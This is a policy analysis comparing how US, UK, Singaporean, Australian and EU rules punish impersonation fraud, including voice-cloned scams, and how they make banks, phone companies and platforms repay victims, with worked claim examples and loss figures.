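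A digital impersonation is a picture, video or recording of a person made with software, AI or "any other computer-generated or technological means". A reasonable person must be unable to tell it from the real thing. The definition expressly includes altering an authentic recording, so it would cover a fraudster who used ordinary editing software to cut up an executive's speech. It would also cover the Arup call if, as one police account suggested, the pictures were genuine and only the voices were false. An unaltered recording replayed in a false setting is probably not covered, because nothing in the recording is an imitation.

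A skilled human mimic is a harder case. A court would probably require technology to have created the imitation, not just carried it. A prosecutor could argue that a telephone, or at least a voicemail system, is a "technological means" of creating the sound the victim hears, but then almost every phone impersonation would be digital and the condition would exclude very little. US courts also tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. A mimic who disguised his voice with pitch-changing software would probably be covered.

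The bill therefore replaces the question of whether AI was used with an easier one, but prosecutors must still answer it. If a victim remembers a call but has no recording, the prosecutor may be unable to rule out a human mimic. The realism condition also requires evidence, because a crude fake that deceived a frightened grandmother might not deceive a reasonable person, and without a recording the jury could not judge for itself. The definition excludes text, so the bill would cover scam workers' face-swapped video calls but not the weeks of messages they polish with chatbots.

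The maximum prison sentence would be three years, compared with 20 for wire fraud, which has none of these conditions, so the criminal offence would add little. The civil part could matter more, because the FTC could treat a digital impersonation as a breach of one of its rules, which would give it a faster route to refunds for people deceived by a digital clone of a relative. If a human mimic had played the grandson, the FTC would have to take the slower route.

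Another Senate bill, S. 3495, avoids this difference. It would forbid replicating anyone's image or voice with intent to defraud, "including through the use of artificial intelligence". AI is only an example, and a human mimic also replicates a voice.

Supporters of S. 3982 include Microsoft and AARP, which represents older Americans, according to *Senators Blunt Rochester and Sheehy Introduce AI Fraud Accountability Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee, and Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) pairs it with a House version, H.R. 7786. In late August, PRIA's *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026*, a bill-tracking page, listed S. 3982 as introduced, with one cosponsor and no votes. It faces the same January deadline as the other bills.

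### Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud

Since September 1, 2025, it has also been a crime in the United Kingdom for a large organisation to fail to prevent certain frauds. An organisation commits the offence if somebody acting for it, such as an employee, agent or subsidiary, commits such a fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients, and it had no reasonable procedures to prevent this. Home Office guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), defines a large organisation as one with at least two of the following: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. The fine is unlimited, according to the law firm Foot Anstey's *Failure to Prevent Fraud Offence* (2024).

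Prosecutors don't have to charge the person who committed the fraud or show that managers knew about it, but they must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person committed it. The organisation has a defence if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that its procedures were reasonable or that it was reasonable to have none.

An insurer might hire a call centre whose staff clone the voices of bank employees to sell its policies. The insurer could be liable, because the call centre works on its behalf and the sales benefit it. Much of the argument would be about whether the insurer checked calls and complaints, which doesn't depend on the cloning. But if the insurer had supplied the cloning software, a court would probably expect it to have controlled how the call centre used it.

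AI could remove liability. If a sales chatbot invents a guarantee that nobody at the company intended or knew about, there may be no dishonest person and so no underlying fraud.

The offence would not have helped Arup, because outsiders committed the fraud and Arup was the victim. It also does not normally make a voice-cloning company liable for its customers' frauds, because customers do not provide services on the company's behalf.

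| Rule | What must be proved | Against whom | What difference AI makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC impersonation rule | A material false claim to be, or be connected with, a government body or business, in or affecting commerce; knowledge for civil penalties only | The impostor | None |
| S. 3982 (proposed) | Falsely posing as a real or imaginary person, in a realistic depiction made by technological means, with intent to defraud | The impostor | AI is one way to meet the technology condition; a human voice alone probably doesn't meet it |
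| UK failure to prevent fraud | Fraud by someone acting for the organisation, intended to benefit it or its clients | A large organisation, which can prove reasonable procedures as a defence | None to the definition; it may affect which procedures are reasonable, or whether anyone was dishonest |

### Do neutral rules miss what AI changes?

The main objection to neutral rules is that they treat a cloned voice like any other lie, even though AI makes fraud cheaper, more realistic and possible on a larger scale. The usual reply is that these changes already show up in the number of victims and the size of their losses.

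The reply works well for punishment. Imagine a caller who phones 100 people a day and persuades one of them to send $2,000. With AI, he reaches 5,000 people a day, and because the voices are better, 2% of them pay. He now takes $200,000 a day from 100 victims. Cheaper calls and more realistic voices have multiplied the loss by 100, and a court can count that loss without knowing how he did it. Unsuccessful calls can count too. If a court treated each call as a separate violation of the FTC rule, 1,000 calls could in theory bring penalties of $53 million.

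Basing the penalty on the scale of the fraud works less well when the losses are small and scattered. A fraudster who takes $400 from each of 500 people has stolen $200,000, but dozens of police forces may each see a few small complaints, and many victims will not complain. The scale affects the penalty only after somebody has connected the cases. Phone numbers, web addresses and bank accounts can connect them. Knowing that each call used AI would do so only if investigators could trace the calls to the same customer of an AI company.

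Losses also don't capture AI's effect on the number of offenders. If cheap tools bring in ten times as many fraudsters, total harm may rise greatly even if each one causes only modest losses. A longer sentence for using AI would address this only if it deterred people, which is doubtful when so few expect to be caught. The FTC's dozen cases in just over two years suggest a shortage of investigations, and requiring proof of AI would make each one longer.

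The objection is stronger when applied to what particular rules cover. The FTC's rule covers impersonation of businesses and government bodies but not of relatives, whose voices are now easy to copy. Rutgers law students pointed out that it might also leave out former officials. A rule against posing as any person for financial gain would close both gaps, and it would also cover people who mimic a voice without AI.

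### Offenders who are abroad or unknown

None of these rules does much against a fraudster whom nobody can find. S. 3982 would apply to conduct outside the United States, but other countries might still not arrest anybody. The bill would also give the FTC 90 days to list the ten foreign countries where the most violations harming people in the US originate, so that it could seek agreements with them. The FTC would need to know where the frauds came from and which of them were digital impersonations. The FBI's figures show that nobody is close to knowing how many were digital impersonations, let alone which ones. A list based on all impersonation fraud would be easier to compile and probably just as useful.

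Cooperation can work, as the arrests in Spain and the UK for the New York case show. It is much harder where local officials protect the scam compounds.

The British offence can apply to a foreign organisation if part of the fraud, or the gain or loss, took place in the UK. But it is meant for established organisations that can be expected to have compliance procedures, not for criminal gangs abroad.

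The authorities can sometimes act against a fraudulent website without establishing who ran it or whether a chatbot wrote it. At the FTC's request, domain registrars, the companies that register web addresses, took down 13 websites posing as the agency in the rule's first year, and the total had reached 19 by October 2026. However, a fraudster can quickly register another address. Several groups had asked the FTC to make registrars verify their customers' identities and disclose them to investigators and victims, but the FTC declined, saying that this was outside the rule's scope.

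In September 2026 the FTC asked for comments on whether to update its impersonation rule, or act in some other way, to stop online platforms from optimising advertisements in ways that may spread impersonation scams. It gave no details of possible changes, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role* (2026). A duty on platforms would give the agency a defendant it could find, and it would not matter whether the face in the advertisement was a deepfake, a lookalike or a stolen photograph.

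## Making banks repay victims: the United Kingdom's rule

Banks, like online platforms, are easier to find than impostors. Since October 7, 2024, the United Kingdom has required banks and other payment firms to repay most consumers who lose money to authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks the victim into making the payment. Parliament ordered the change in 2023, and the Payment Systems Regulator wrote the rule. The UK is the only country that makes such repayment compulsory, according to a 2026 report by Seers, a Reuters journalist.

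### Who can claim, and how much

Individuals, very small businesses and small charities can claim. A company the size of Arup cannot. The money must have gone from one UK account to another over Faster Payments, which carries most ordinary bank transfers, or CHAPS, which people mainly use for large sums such as house purchases. The main terms come from the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025):

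| Term | What the rule provides |
|---|---|
| Cap | £85,000 per claim |
| Excess | The victim's bank may hold back up to £100 |
| Time limit for the victim | 13 months after the last payment |
| Time limit for the bank | Five business days, or up to 35 if it has to wait for information |
| Who pays | The victim's bank repays the victim, then collects half from the firm that received the money |
| Exceptions | The customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent |
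| Vulnerable customers | The bank cannot apply the excess or the negligence exception |

The rule does not cover international payments, cryptocurrency, payments for unlawful purposes or transfers to an account that the customer controls.

A bank that refuses a claim because the victim was grossly negligent must prove that the victim showed a "significant degree of carelessness" by ignoring a warning, reporting the fraud late, refusing reasonable requests for information, or refusing to involve the police. The warning must concern the particular payment and make clear how likely it is to be a scam, so a general message about scams does not count.

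### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a retired teacher gets a call in her son's voice, saying he has had a car accident and needs money for a lawyer. She sends £6,060 to an account at one firm and £4,040 to an account at another. Her real son calls that evening, and she reports the fraud to her bank.

The bank must alert the two receiving firms within two hours. It must then establish that she authorised the payments, that they went through a covered system to UK accounts she didn't control, and that somebody deceived her about the recipient or the purpose. The bank can establish most of this from the payment records, and her son can confirm that he never called.

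The bank deducts the £100 excess from her £10,100 loss and repays £10,000. The two receiving firms owe the bank half of that, split in proportion to what each received, so one pays £3,000 and the other £2,000. The bank bears the remaining £5,000. If it waives the excess, she gets the full £10,100, but the receiving firms still pay only £5,000 between them. If she had lost £120,000, she would have had a right to only £85,000. Her bank could have paid her more, but it could not have made the receiving firms share the extra cost.

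Nobody has to establish whether AI produced the voice at any step in this process. The rule covers all authorised push payment fraud, whatever the method, so the sums would be the same if a human mimic had called. The teacher also does not have to prove any of the four facts she would need in a lawsuit against a voice-cloning company. AI might come up if the bank accused her of gross negligence, because a convincing voice would help to explain why she paid. Even then, the burden of proof would be on the bank, and she would not have to show that the voice was synthetic.

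Firms applying the rule must still make a difficult judgement about whether the recipient was dishonest. A builder who takes a £5,000 deposit and never returns may be a fraudster or may have gone bankrupt. The payment record looks the same in both cases, but the rule excludes the second as a civil dispute. By the end of March 2026, customers had made about 438,300 claims, and firms had judged 301,500 of them to be within the rule, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Civil disputes are one reason for rejecting the rest.

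### Who has a reason to prevent the fraud

Many large banks already repaid victims under a voluntary code. In 2023, firms that had signed the code repaid 68% of the money their customers lost, while most of the others repaid 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned. The firms whose accounts received the stolen money generally paid nothing, so those accounts cost them little.

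The equal split of repayments between the victim's bank and the firm that received the money gave receiving firms a financial reason to stop "mules", people who receive or pass on stolen money. Suppose that one in every 1,000 new accounts at a firm belongs to a mule, and that each mule receives £10,000 that the victims' banks later repay. The firm's half is £5,000 per mule, or £5 for every account it opens. An identity check that costs £2 per account and stops half the mules saves the firm £2.50 per account, which is more than the check costs. Before the rule, the check would have saved the firm nothing in repayments. The firm also saves as much by stopping a mule with a genuine passport as by stopping one with an AI-made licence, so it has a reason to choose whichever checks find the most mules.

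This matters most for smaller firms. In 2024, firms outside the 14 largest banking groups handled 19% of consumer Faster Payments by value but received 34% of the stolen money, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams performance report* (2026).

Frontier Economics found that the five firms that had received the most stolen money, relative to their total payments, cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some did not cut theirs at all. Frontier Economics takes this as evidence that the rule worked, because the firms that stood to lose most improved most.

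The pattern alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because firms that had an unusually bad year in 2023 would tend to improve afterwards even without a rule, and the worst firms had the most room to improve. But the highest rates were 25 to 40 times the lowest, too large a gap to blame mainly on one bad year, and firms' own accounts support the review's conclusion. One firm that had not signed the voluntary code said the prospect of repayments led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. It introduced new detection models, began holding risky payments and monitored incoming money more closely. Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

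### Checking names, delaying payments and finding mules

Three other measures help firms stop a payment or recover the money. The oldest is Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. The largest banking groups have used it since 2020, and smaller firms adopted it later. If a caller with a cloned voice poses as a solicitor and gives the number of a mule's account, the customer sees that the names differ. The check can fail if the fraudster explains the difference in advance, for example by saying the solicitor uses a partner's account, or if the account's name fits the story.

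Banks can also delay outgoing payments that they suspect are fraudulent. Grant Thornton's *Balancing risk and trust* notes that legislation introduced alongside the repayment rule gives them more time to process these payments. A bank with reasonable grounds for suspicion can take up to four business days. The repayment rule gives it a reason to do so, since releasing the teacher's £10,100 would cost it £5,000. Staff often use the delay to phone the customer, which firms call "breaking the spell".

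The third measure is to find mule accounts and freeze the money before it moves on. Most firms in the Frontier review had introduced new monitoring of incoming payments or bought tools for it, but fewer had acted against the accounts to which mules forward the money. Firms also said they still had trouble sharing data in real time. Sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims, so most of the money victims got back came from the firms rather than the fraudsters.

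### How much victims get back

Firms repaid £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88% of the money lost in claims they accepted as within the rule. They closed 82% of claims within five business days. Frontier Economics puts the repayment rate at 65%, up from 54% before the rule, because it also counts losses that the rule excludes. Both figures can be right. If three-quarters of the money lost falls within the rule and firms repay 88% of that, they repay 66% of the total. The 88% measures how well firms apply the rule, but the 65% is a better guide to what a victim can expect before knowing whether the rule covers the case.

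Repayments also vary between firms, from 21% to 94% of losses. Differences in record-keeping and in how many customers fell for scams the rule excludes partly explain this, but firms also apply the rule differently. One rejected more than a quarter of claims for lack of caution by the customer, while others rejected none on that ground.

The 13-month limit may exclude many victims of the most expensive scams. Refundee, a company that represents fraud victims, found that its clients took an average of 18 months to report an investment scam. Its 594 cases are not a random sample, and a few very late reports could raise the average. Still, people who receive false statements showing profits have no reason to complain until they try to withdraw the money. The regulator says it will look at the time limit as part of its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026), which schedules a formal consultation for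 December 2026 and a decision for May 2027.

### Did fraud fall?

Repaying victims moves the loss to payment firms but does not reduce what fraudsters take. Banks' trade association makes this point in UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which accepts that the rule has improved outcomes for victims but says that it is not stopping fraud. Its figures seem to contradict those of Frontier Economics:

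| Source and measure | Periods compared | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Economics: scam payments per month | April–December 2023 and the year from October 2024 | 39,600 to 34,700 (−12%) |
| Frontier Economics: money lost, by date of the scam | The same | −21%, or £73 million a year |
| UK Finance: money lost, by date the firm closed the claim | 2024 and 2025 | +19%, to £576 million |
| UK Finance: the same measure | First half of 2025 and of 2026 | +22%, to £316 million |

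The last figure comes from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

Much of the difference comes from how the two sources date losses. If a victim paid a fake investment company in early 2024 and the bank closed the claim in 2025, UK Finance would count the loss in 2025, although the rule did not yet exist when the victim paid. Frontier Economics would count it in 2024. But to compare like with like, Frontier counted only money lost in scams that victims reported within six months, so its 21% fall is weak evidence about investment scams. UK Finance's totals are also broader, including business customers and international payments.

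Late reports of scams from before the rule will explain less of the rise as time passes. A scam reported in the first half of 2026, 18 months after the victim paid, dates from the second half of 2024, around the time the rule began. If UK Finance's figures are still rising in 2027, late reports will no longer be a good explanation.

Even an accurate before-and-after comparison cannot show what would have happened without the rule, because it applied to all firms at once and there was no comparison group. If losses would otherwise have risen by 10%, a fall of 21% would mean that the rule had prevented 28% of losses (1 − 0.79/1.10). If they would have fallen by 10% anyway, it had prevented only 12% (1 − 0.79/0.90). Frontier Economics thinks that losses would have risen, partly because AI has given fraudsters better tools, but it could not measure this. There is also evidence that losses would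 have fallen. The number of cases fell by 20% in 2024, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025), and the rule applied only to the last three months of that year. But some firms had tightened their controls in preparation for the rule, so it may have caused part of that fall too.

The rule probably reduced the scams it covers. Firms said it had led them to change their behaviour, and they changed most where they had most to lose. The size of the reduction is much less certain. This evaluation did not require anyone to identify which scams used AI, as a count of AI-related fraud would.

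### Careless customers and false claims

One objection is that people who expect repayment will take less care, which economists call moral hazard. The £100 excess is meant to discourage this. It is a small part of a £10,000 loss, but a customer who pays £80 for shoes that don't exist may get nothing back.

The regulator sees no sign that customers have become much less careful, since firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of caution. But firms told Frontier Economics that the negligence exception was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless, so the 3% covers only cases where they could prove serious carelessness. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the rule. The rest cannot have become careless because of it, so the objection will be easier to test if awareness grows.

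Customers might also invent scams, for example by sending money to a friend and claiming to have been deceived. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value for this reason. A few firms suspected that false claims had increased but lacked the evidence to reject them. The true share is probably higher, but nothing suggests that false claims make up a large part of the total.

### Delays and the cost to small firms

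Delaying suspicious payments also delays some honest ones. Before the rule, the regulator estimated that delays and other friction would cost consumers between £6 million and £25 million a year. Frontier Economics did not make its own estimate, but it found that firms mostly interrupted riskier payments, such as those abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, and that use of Faster Payments continued to grow. This suggests that delays haven't driven many people away from the system, but it doesn't show how often banks held up honest payments, such as house deposits.

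Total repayments by firms did not change, because higher repayment rates offset the fall in fraud. But firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year on preventing fraud, handling claims and reporting. Most could absorb this, though the annual repayments of one firm in the review rose by the equivalent of 2.6% of its revenue, which would be serious for a business with a thin profit margin.

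The Payment Systems Regulator capped reimbursement at £85,000 partly to protect firms' finances, according to its *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024). Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that the rule had driven firms out of the market, though its review covered only the first year. Some of the burden on small firms is intended, because a firm that receives a lot of stolen money now has to help repay it.

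### Fraud that moves to other kinds of payment

Fraudsters can avoid the rule by having victims pay in a way it doesn't cover. Losses from payments to foreign accounts were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million to £60 million in 2025. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million over the same two years. In a typical case, the victim moves money to an account in their own name at an exchange, buys cryptocurrency and sends it to the fraudster. The rule doesn't cover the first transfer because the victim controls the receiving account, and it doesn't cover the second because the cryptocurrency isn't sent through a payment system the rule covers.

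Because foreign losses were stable earlier, it is more likely that the rule caused some of the increase. The evidence is weaker for cryptocurrency losses, which were already growing in mid-2023, before the regulator had finalised the rule. The consumer group Which? (2026) also points to a sharp increase in scams involving transfers between accounts at the same bank, which the compulsory scheme does not cover either.

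Frontier Economics first subtracted firms' extra costs from the £73 million fall in fraud, which left a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. It then added £18 million for a likely fall in scams that victims had not yet reported, and subtracted £39 million, assuming the rule had caused the whole increase in foreign losses. The result ranged from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier still thinks the true figure is positive, because it expects fraud would have grown without the rule.

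These gaps depend on the payment rail, the system that moves the money, not on AI. A victim fooled by a cloned voice is repaid if the money goes to a mule's account in the UK, but has no right to repayment if it goes to an account abroad. Extending the rule to payments abroad would be difficult because the regulator can't make a foreign bank pay half of the repayment. Stopping the fraud before the victim pays would avoid this problem, which is one reason UK Finance wants stronger duties on platforms and phone companies.

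### The United States: weaker rights and fast freezes

US victims generally have less protection. Federal law limits a customer's loss when somebody else makes an electronic transfer from their account without permission, but not when a fraudster persuades the customer to make the transfer. A victim who reveals a password that a caller then uses to take $5,000 can usually get most or all of it back, while one who sends the caller $5,000 usually has no right to repayment, although some banks voluntarily repay victims of certain impostor scams. A bank receiving a wire transfer may generally rely on the account number even if the payee's name doesn't match, unless it knows about the difference.

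For many Americans, the best hope is to have the money frozen before it leaves the receiving account. The FBI has had a team for this since 2018. A victim reports the payment through the FBI's website, and if the case meets certain criteria, the team asks the receiving bank to freeze the account, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. If the money has already moved to an account at another bank, the team can ask that bank too. The team works with FinCEN on transfers abroad.

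In 2025, the team tried to freeze payments in 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion. Banks froze $679 million, which the FBI calls a 58% success rate. The rate was 61% for domestic transfers and works out to about 52% for international ones. Frozen money still has to go through a legal or banking process before the victim gets it back.

The 58% applies only to cases in which the team tried a freeze. Those cases make up less than 1% of the online fraud complaints the FBI received that year, and the frozen money equals about 4% of reported losses. The cases were unusually large, averaging about $298,000 each. Among people aged 60 and over, the team acted in 642 incidents and froze $33 million, compared with reported losses of $7.7 billion. A victim who reports a scam a month later, or who paid in cryptocurrency, has a far smaller chance of recovering the money.

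When freezing works, it depends on account records and speed, not on how the fraudster produced the message. In March 2025, a victim in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account after receiving an email that appeared to come from a company handling a property purchase. The FBI had the account frozen and learned that its owner was also a scam victim, whom fraudsters had told to forward $1 million to Hong Kong. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account from the earlier case and alerted the city's bank, which recalled the payment.

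## Duties on banks, phone companies and platforms: Singapore and Australia

Under the UK rule, most victims get their money back even if their bank did nothing wrong. Singapore and Australia instead make companies pay when they have failed in a duty to prevent scams. Both countries' rules cover banks and phone companies, and Australia's also cover online platforms. Neither country requires anyone to prove that the fraudster used AI. But in Singapore the victim's right to compensation depends on other facts about the fraudster's method, which can be just as hard to establish.

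### Singapore's list of duties

The Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on December 16, 2024. It is a set of guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which is the central bank and financial regulator, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates phone companies. The duties in the table come from *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* (Goh and Tok, 2024). The last column is an inference.

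| Duty | Who has it | What would reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Block high-risk actions for 12 hours after someone activates a digital security token or logs in on a new device | Banks and e-wallet firms | The times of the activation and the action |
| Send instant alerts about such activations, high-risk actions and outgoing payments | Banks and e-wallet firms | The log of messages sent |
| Offer a reporting line and a "kill switch" to block the account, day and night | Banks and e-wallet firms | Whether they worked when the customer tried them |
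| Watch for payments that rapidly drain a large account | Banks and e-wallet firms | The balance and the payments over 24 hours |
| Take text messages that display a sender's name only from authorised bulk-messaging companies, and block all others | Phone companies | The route the message took |
| Filter out text messages with malicious links | Phone companies | Whether the filter was running |

MAS added the duty to watch for accounts being drained after a public consultation, and gave firms six more months to comply. The duty applies if an account held at least S$50,000 and more than half of its balance is transferred out within 24 hours. The bank must then block the payment or hold it for at least 24 hours, according to MAS's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026).

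### One loss from start to finish

Suppose a woman with S$80,000 in her account receives a text message that appears to come from her bank. She follows its link to a copy of the bank's website and enters her login details and a one-time code. At 9 p.m. the fraudster uses them to activate a security token on his own phone.

The investigation starts with the bank. If the bank let the fraudster add his account as a new payee and send himself money at 11 p.m., it broke the 12-hour rule and must bear the whole loss. If he waited until 10 the next morning and the bank had sent every alert, its liability depends on the size of the payment. The bank should have held a payment of S$45,000, which is more than half the balance, and must repay her. If the payment was S$38,000, which is less than half, the bank has met its duties.

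The phone company is next in line for liability. If the message displayed the bank's name but came from an unauthorised bulk-messaging company, the phone company must pay the S$38,000. If the message arrived through WhatsApp, the phone company broke no duty either, and the woman bears the loss.

The firms have 21 business days to investigate a simple case and 45 for a complex one. If both the bank and the phone company failed, the bank pays everything. In MAS and IMDA's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore And Infocomm Media Development Authority Of Singapore Announce* (2024), an IMDA official explained this order of liability by calling phone companies "a supporting infrastructure provider" for financial firms. The order makes claims simple to decide, but a phone company that failed pays nothing whenever the bank failed too.

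### The scams it leaves out

The framework covers only phishing in which the fraudster impersonates a real business or government body and the victim reveals account details on a fake website or app, leading to a payment the victim did not authorise. A cloned voice could play a part in several kinds of fraud, with different results:

- A caller sounds like the customer's son, and she sends him S$30,000. The framework does not cover this, because she authorised the payment.
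- A caller sounds like an employee of her bank, and she reads out her login details and a one-time code, which he uses to take S$30,000. She did not authorise the payment, but she revealed the details on the telephone and not on a fake website, so the framework probably does not cover this either.
- The same caller directs her to a fake banking website, where she types in the details. The framework covers this, and she gets her money back if the bank or phone company broke a duty.

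Replacing the cloned voice with a human mimic would not change any of these results.

In most scams, as in the call from the son, the victim makes the transfer. MAS reported that this happened in 79% of scam cases in the first half of 2025, and the share was about 8 in 10 a year later, according to *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026* (Chua, 2026). MAS says it has not put more of this loss on banks because even sophisticated software struggles to distinguish a payment made under deception from an ordinary one, and a substantial number of the payments banks flag turn out to be legitimate. This is a good reason not to expect banks to stop every such payment, but a weaker reason for leaving the victim with the whole loss, since the UK has shown that firms can repay victims even when they could not spot the fraud.

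Limiting the framework to phishing also creates a problem of proof. The Financial Industry Disputes Resolution Centre (Fidrec) received 2,646 claims in the year to June 2025, and 49% involved scams and fraud. Its chief executive, Eunice Chua, said that people often could not tell whether they had lost their details by clicking a phishing link or through malicious software on their phone. The framework covers the first and excludes the second. Koh (2025) reported in *Consumer-institution financial disputes hit record high* that the framework is "not commonly used by Fidrec" because of this and its narrow scope. Victims who cannot say how a thief got their password face much the same problem as victims who cannot say whether a voice was synthetic.

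A tribunal can sometimes infer how a fraud happened when direct proof is missing. *Phishing scam victim's bank claim dismissed* (Toh, 2026) describes a man who had entered his credit card details on a site he found through a TikTok advertisement. He was not sure whether it was a phishing site. Somebody added the card to Apple Pay and made 22 payments with it in June 2024. The magistrate found it more likely than not that the man had revealed his details and a one-time code in a phishing scam, partly because the alternative, a compromised phone, seemed less likely.

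The man still lost his claim for S$3,456, because he had ignored four alerts and his card agreement made him liable for gross negligence. The framework was not yet in force, and it might not have helped him. The bank had sent alerts about Apple Pay, though none about the payments themselves, which were all below its default threshold of S$500. TikTok, not a phone company, had carried the advertisement, and the framework gives platforms no duties.

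### Australia's general duty

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act, passed in February 2025, is broader. It requires companies in designated sectors to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams, and to have internal policies for doing so. For a bank, this might mean warning customers, monitoring payments, sharing what it learns about fraudsters, freezing accounts and handling complaints properly. Because the Act is not limited to phishing, it can cover customers who sent the money themselves.

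On May 28, 2026, the Australian government designated parts of the banking, telecommunications and digital platform sectors. The designated platforms are messaging, search and social media services (Australian Treasury, *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework—Regulated Sectors) Designation 2026*, 2026). The draft rules include size tests for platforms, based on 200,000 average monthly users in Australia and global revenue of more than A$1 billion (Australian Treasury, *Guide to Scams Prevention Framework rules and sector codes consultation*, 2026). A small dating app may therefore have no duties.

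The maximum penalty is A$50 million per contravention, and victims can sue for damages, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026). Most victims will probably use the complaints system instead of going to court. They complain first to the company and can then go to an independent scheme. The government chose the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, which already handles complaints about banks, to run the scheme. In September 2026 the Authority reached an agreement with the telecommunications ombudsman on scam cases that cross sectors, as Libatique (2026) reported in *AFCA-TIO agreement puts cross-sector scam liability in focus*.

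The Australian government has also proposed automatic compensation for verified losses under A$3,000, without a full investigation. If Australian losses resemble American ones, this could settle most claims, since more than half of the scams in Gallup's survey cost the victim US$500 or less. It would cover a much smaller share of the money lost. Someone who lost A$3,200 would still have to go through the full process.

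Most of this is not yet in force. The government published draft codes for each sector on the day it designated them, and took comments until June 25. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Australia scams prevention draft code and rules released* (2026), companies had to join the independent complaints scheme by September 1, 2026, and most duties are expected to start on March 31, 2027. The Australian National Audit Office had said the sector duties would begin by mid-2026. At the end of 2026, an Australian victim can therefore complain to that scheme about a bank, but cannot yet rely on most of the new duties.

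### A checklist or a standard

The two schemes require different evidence. In Singapore, a claim about the 12-hour rule needs two timestamps from the bank's computer, and nobody has to decide whether the bank was careless. In Australia, someone must decide what a reasonable bank would have done, and the relevant documents are mostly held by the bank. If several companies are involved, they will also argue about which one should have stopped the scam, and Australia has no fixed order like Singapore's to settle the dispute.

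The Australian design copes better with new methods of fraud. If fraudsters move from text messages to social media advertisements, Singapore's phone companies can meet every duty while losses continue. A bank can also meet its duties when an account holding S$49,000 is emptied, because the balance is below the threshold for the surveillance duty. Singapore's list of duties also takes time to change. MAS and IMDA consulted on the original duties in October 2023, and the surveillance duty that respondents asked for did not bind banks until June 2025.

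A duty to take reasonable steps can become stricter without a new law. For example, some banks identify telephone customers by their voice. As voice cloning improves, a regulator could decide that relying on voice alone is no longer reasonable, without having to prove that any particular call was synthetic. It could rely on the known risk of voice cloning, which is much easier to establish than the use of AI in a particular fraud.

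Because Australia's standard leaves banks unsure exactly what the law requires, a bank facing a A$50 million penalty may delay many honest payments to be safe. The sector codes are meant to reduce this risk, and HWL Ebsworth's *Scams Prevention Framework Codes and Rules* describes the drafts as binding and prescriptive. Adding these codes to the standard could combine the advantages of a checklist and a standard, provided that companies that follow the codes still have to deal with dangers the codes don't mention.

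### The European Union's payment rules

Under EU rules that negotiators agreed in November 2025, a payment firm must fully refund a customer whom a fraudster tricked into approving a payment by posing as one of the firm's employees. The customer has to report the fraud to the police and tell the firm, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. The customer does not have to show how the fraudster produced any voice used in the scam.

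For other scams in which customers make the payment themselves, the accounting and consulting firm Ecovis, in *RegRally Insights* (2026), says that the payment firm will be liable if it failed to take adequate measures against fraud. The same cloned-voice call would therefore be treated differently depending on the country and on whose voice the fraudster copied:

| | Caller sounds like a grandson | Caller sounds like a bank employee |
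|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Victim bears the loss | Victim bears the loss |
| Australia, once the duties start | Compensation if a company did not take reasonable steps | The same |
| EU, once the rules apply | Refund if the payment firm's fraud prevention was inadequate | Full refund from the customer's own payment firm |

The EU rules also make online platforms liable to payment firms that have repaid customers, if the platform had been told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. The payment firm needs a record of the notice and evidence that the content stayed up. It also has to connect the victim's payment to that content, which may be difficult if the victim saw an advertisement months earlier and then talked to the fraudster on another app.

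A European Parliament committee approved the agreed text on May 5, 2026, according to MLex's *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers* (2026). Ecovis expected the rules to apply about 21 months after official publication, so they would take effect in 2028 at the earliest.

### What the loss figures can show

Singapore's police recorded 16,821 scams in the first half of 2026, down 14.4% from 19,644 a year earlier. Losses fell 17.9%, from S$500.2 million to S$410.6 million, according to Xinhua's *Singapore scam, cybercrime cases fall 17.9 pct in H1* (2026).

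These figures are encouraging, but they are poor evidence of the framework's effect because it was in force in both periods. Most of the fall was also in scams the framework doesn't cover, where victims made the transfer themselves. If these were 79% of the earlier cases and 80% of the later ones, they fell from about 15,500 to 13,500, or roughly 2,000 of the 2,800 fewer scams. The second percentage is rounded, so the split could be somewhat different. Nobody appears to have published a full evaluation of the framework, and the most informative evidence so far is probably Fidrec's comment that it rarely uses the framework.

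The evidence is better for the measures against scam text messages. IMDA reported that a compulsory register of sender names cut scam cases involving text messages by 70% in three months. A fall this large and fast is hard to explain by chance, but some fraudsters may have moved to other channels, and the figure does not measure how many did.

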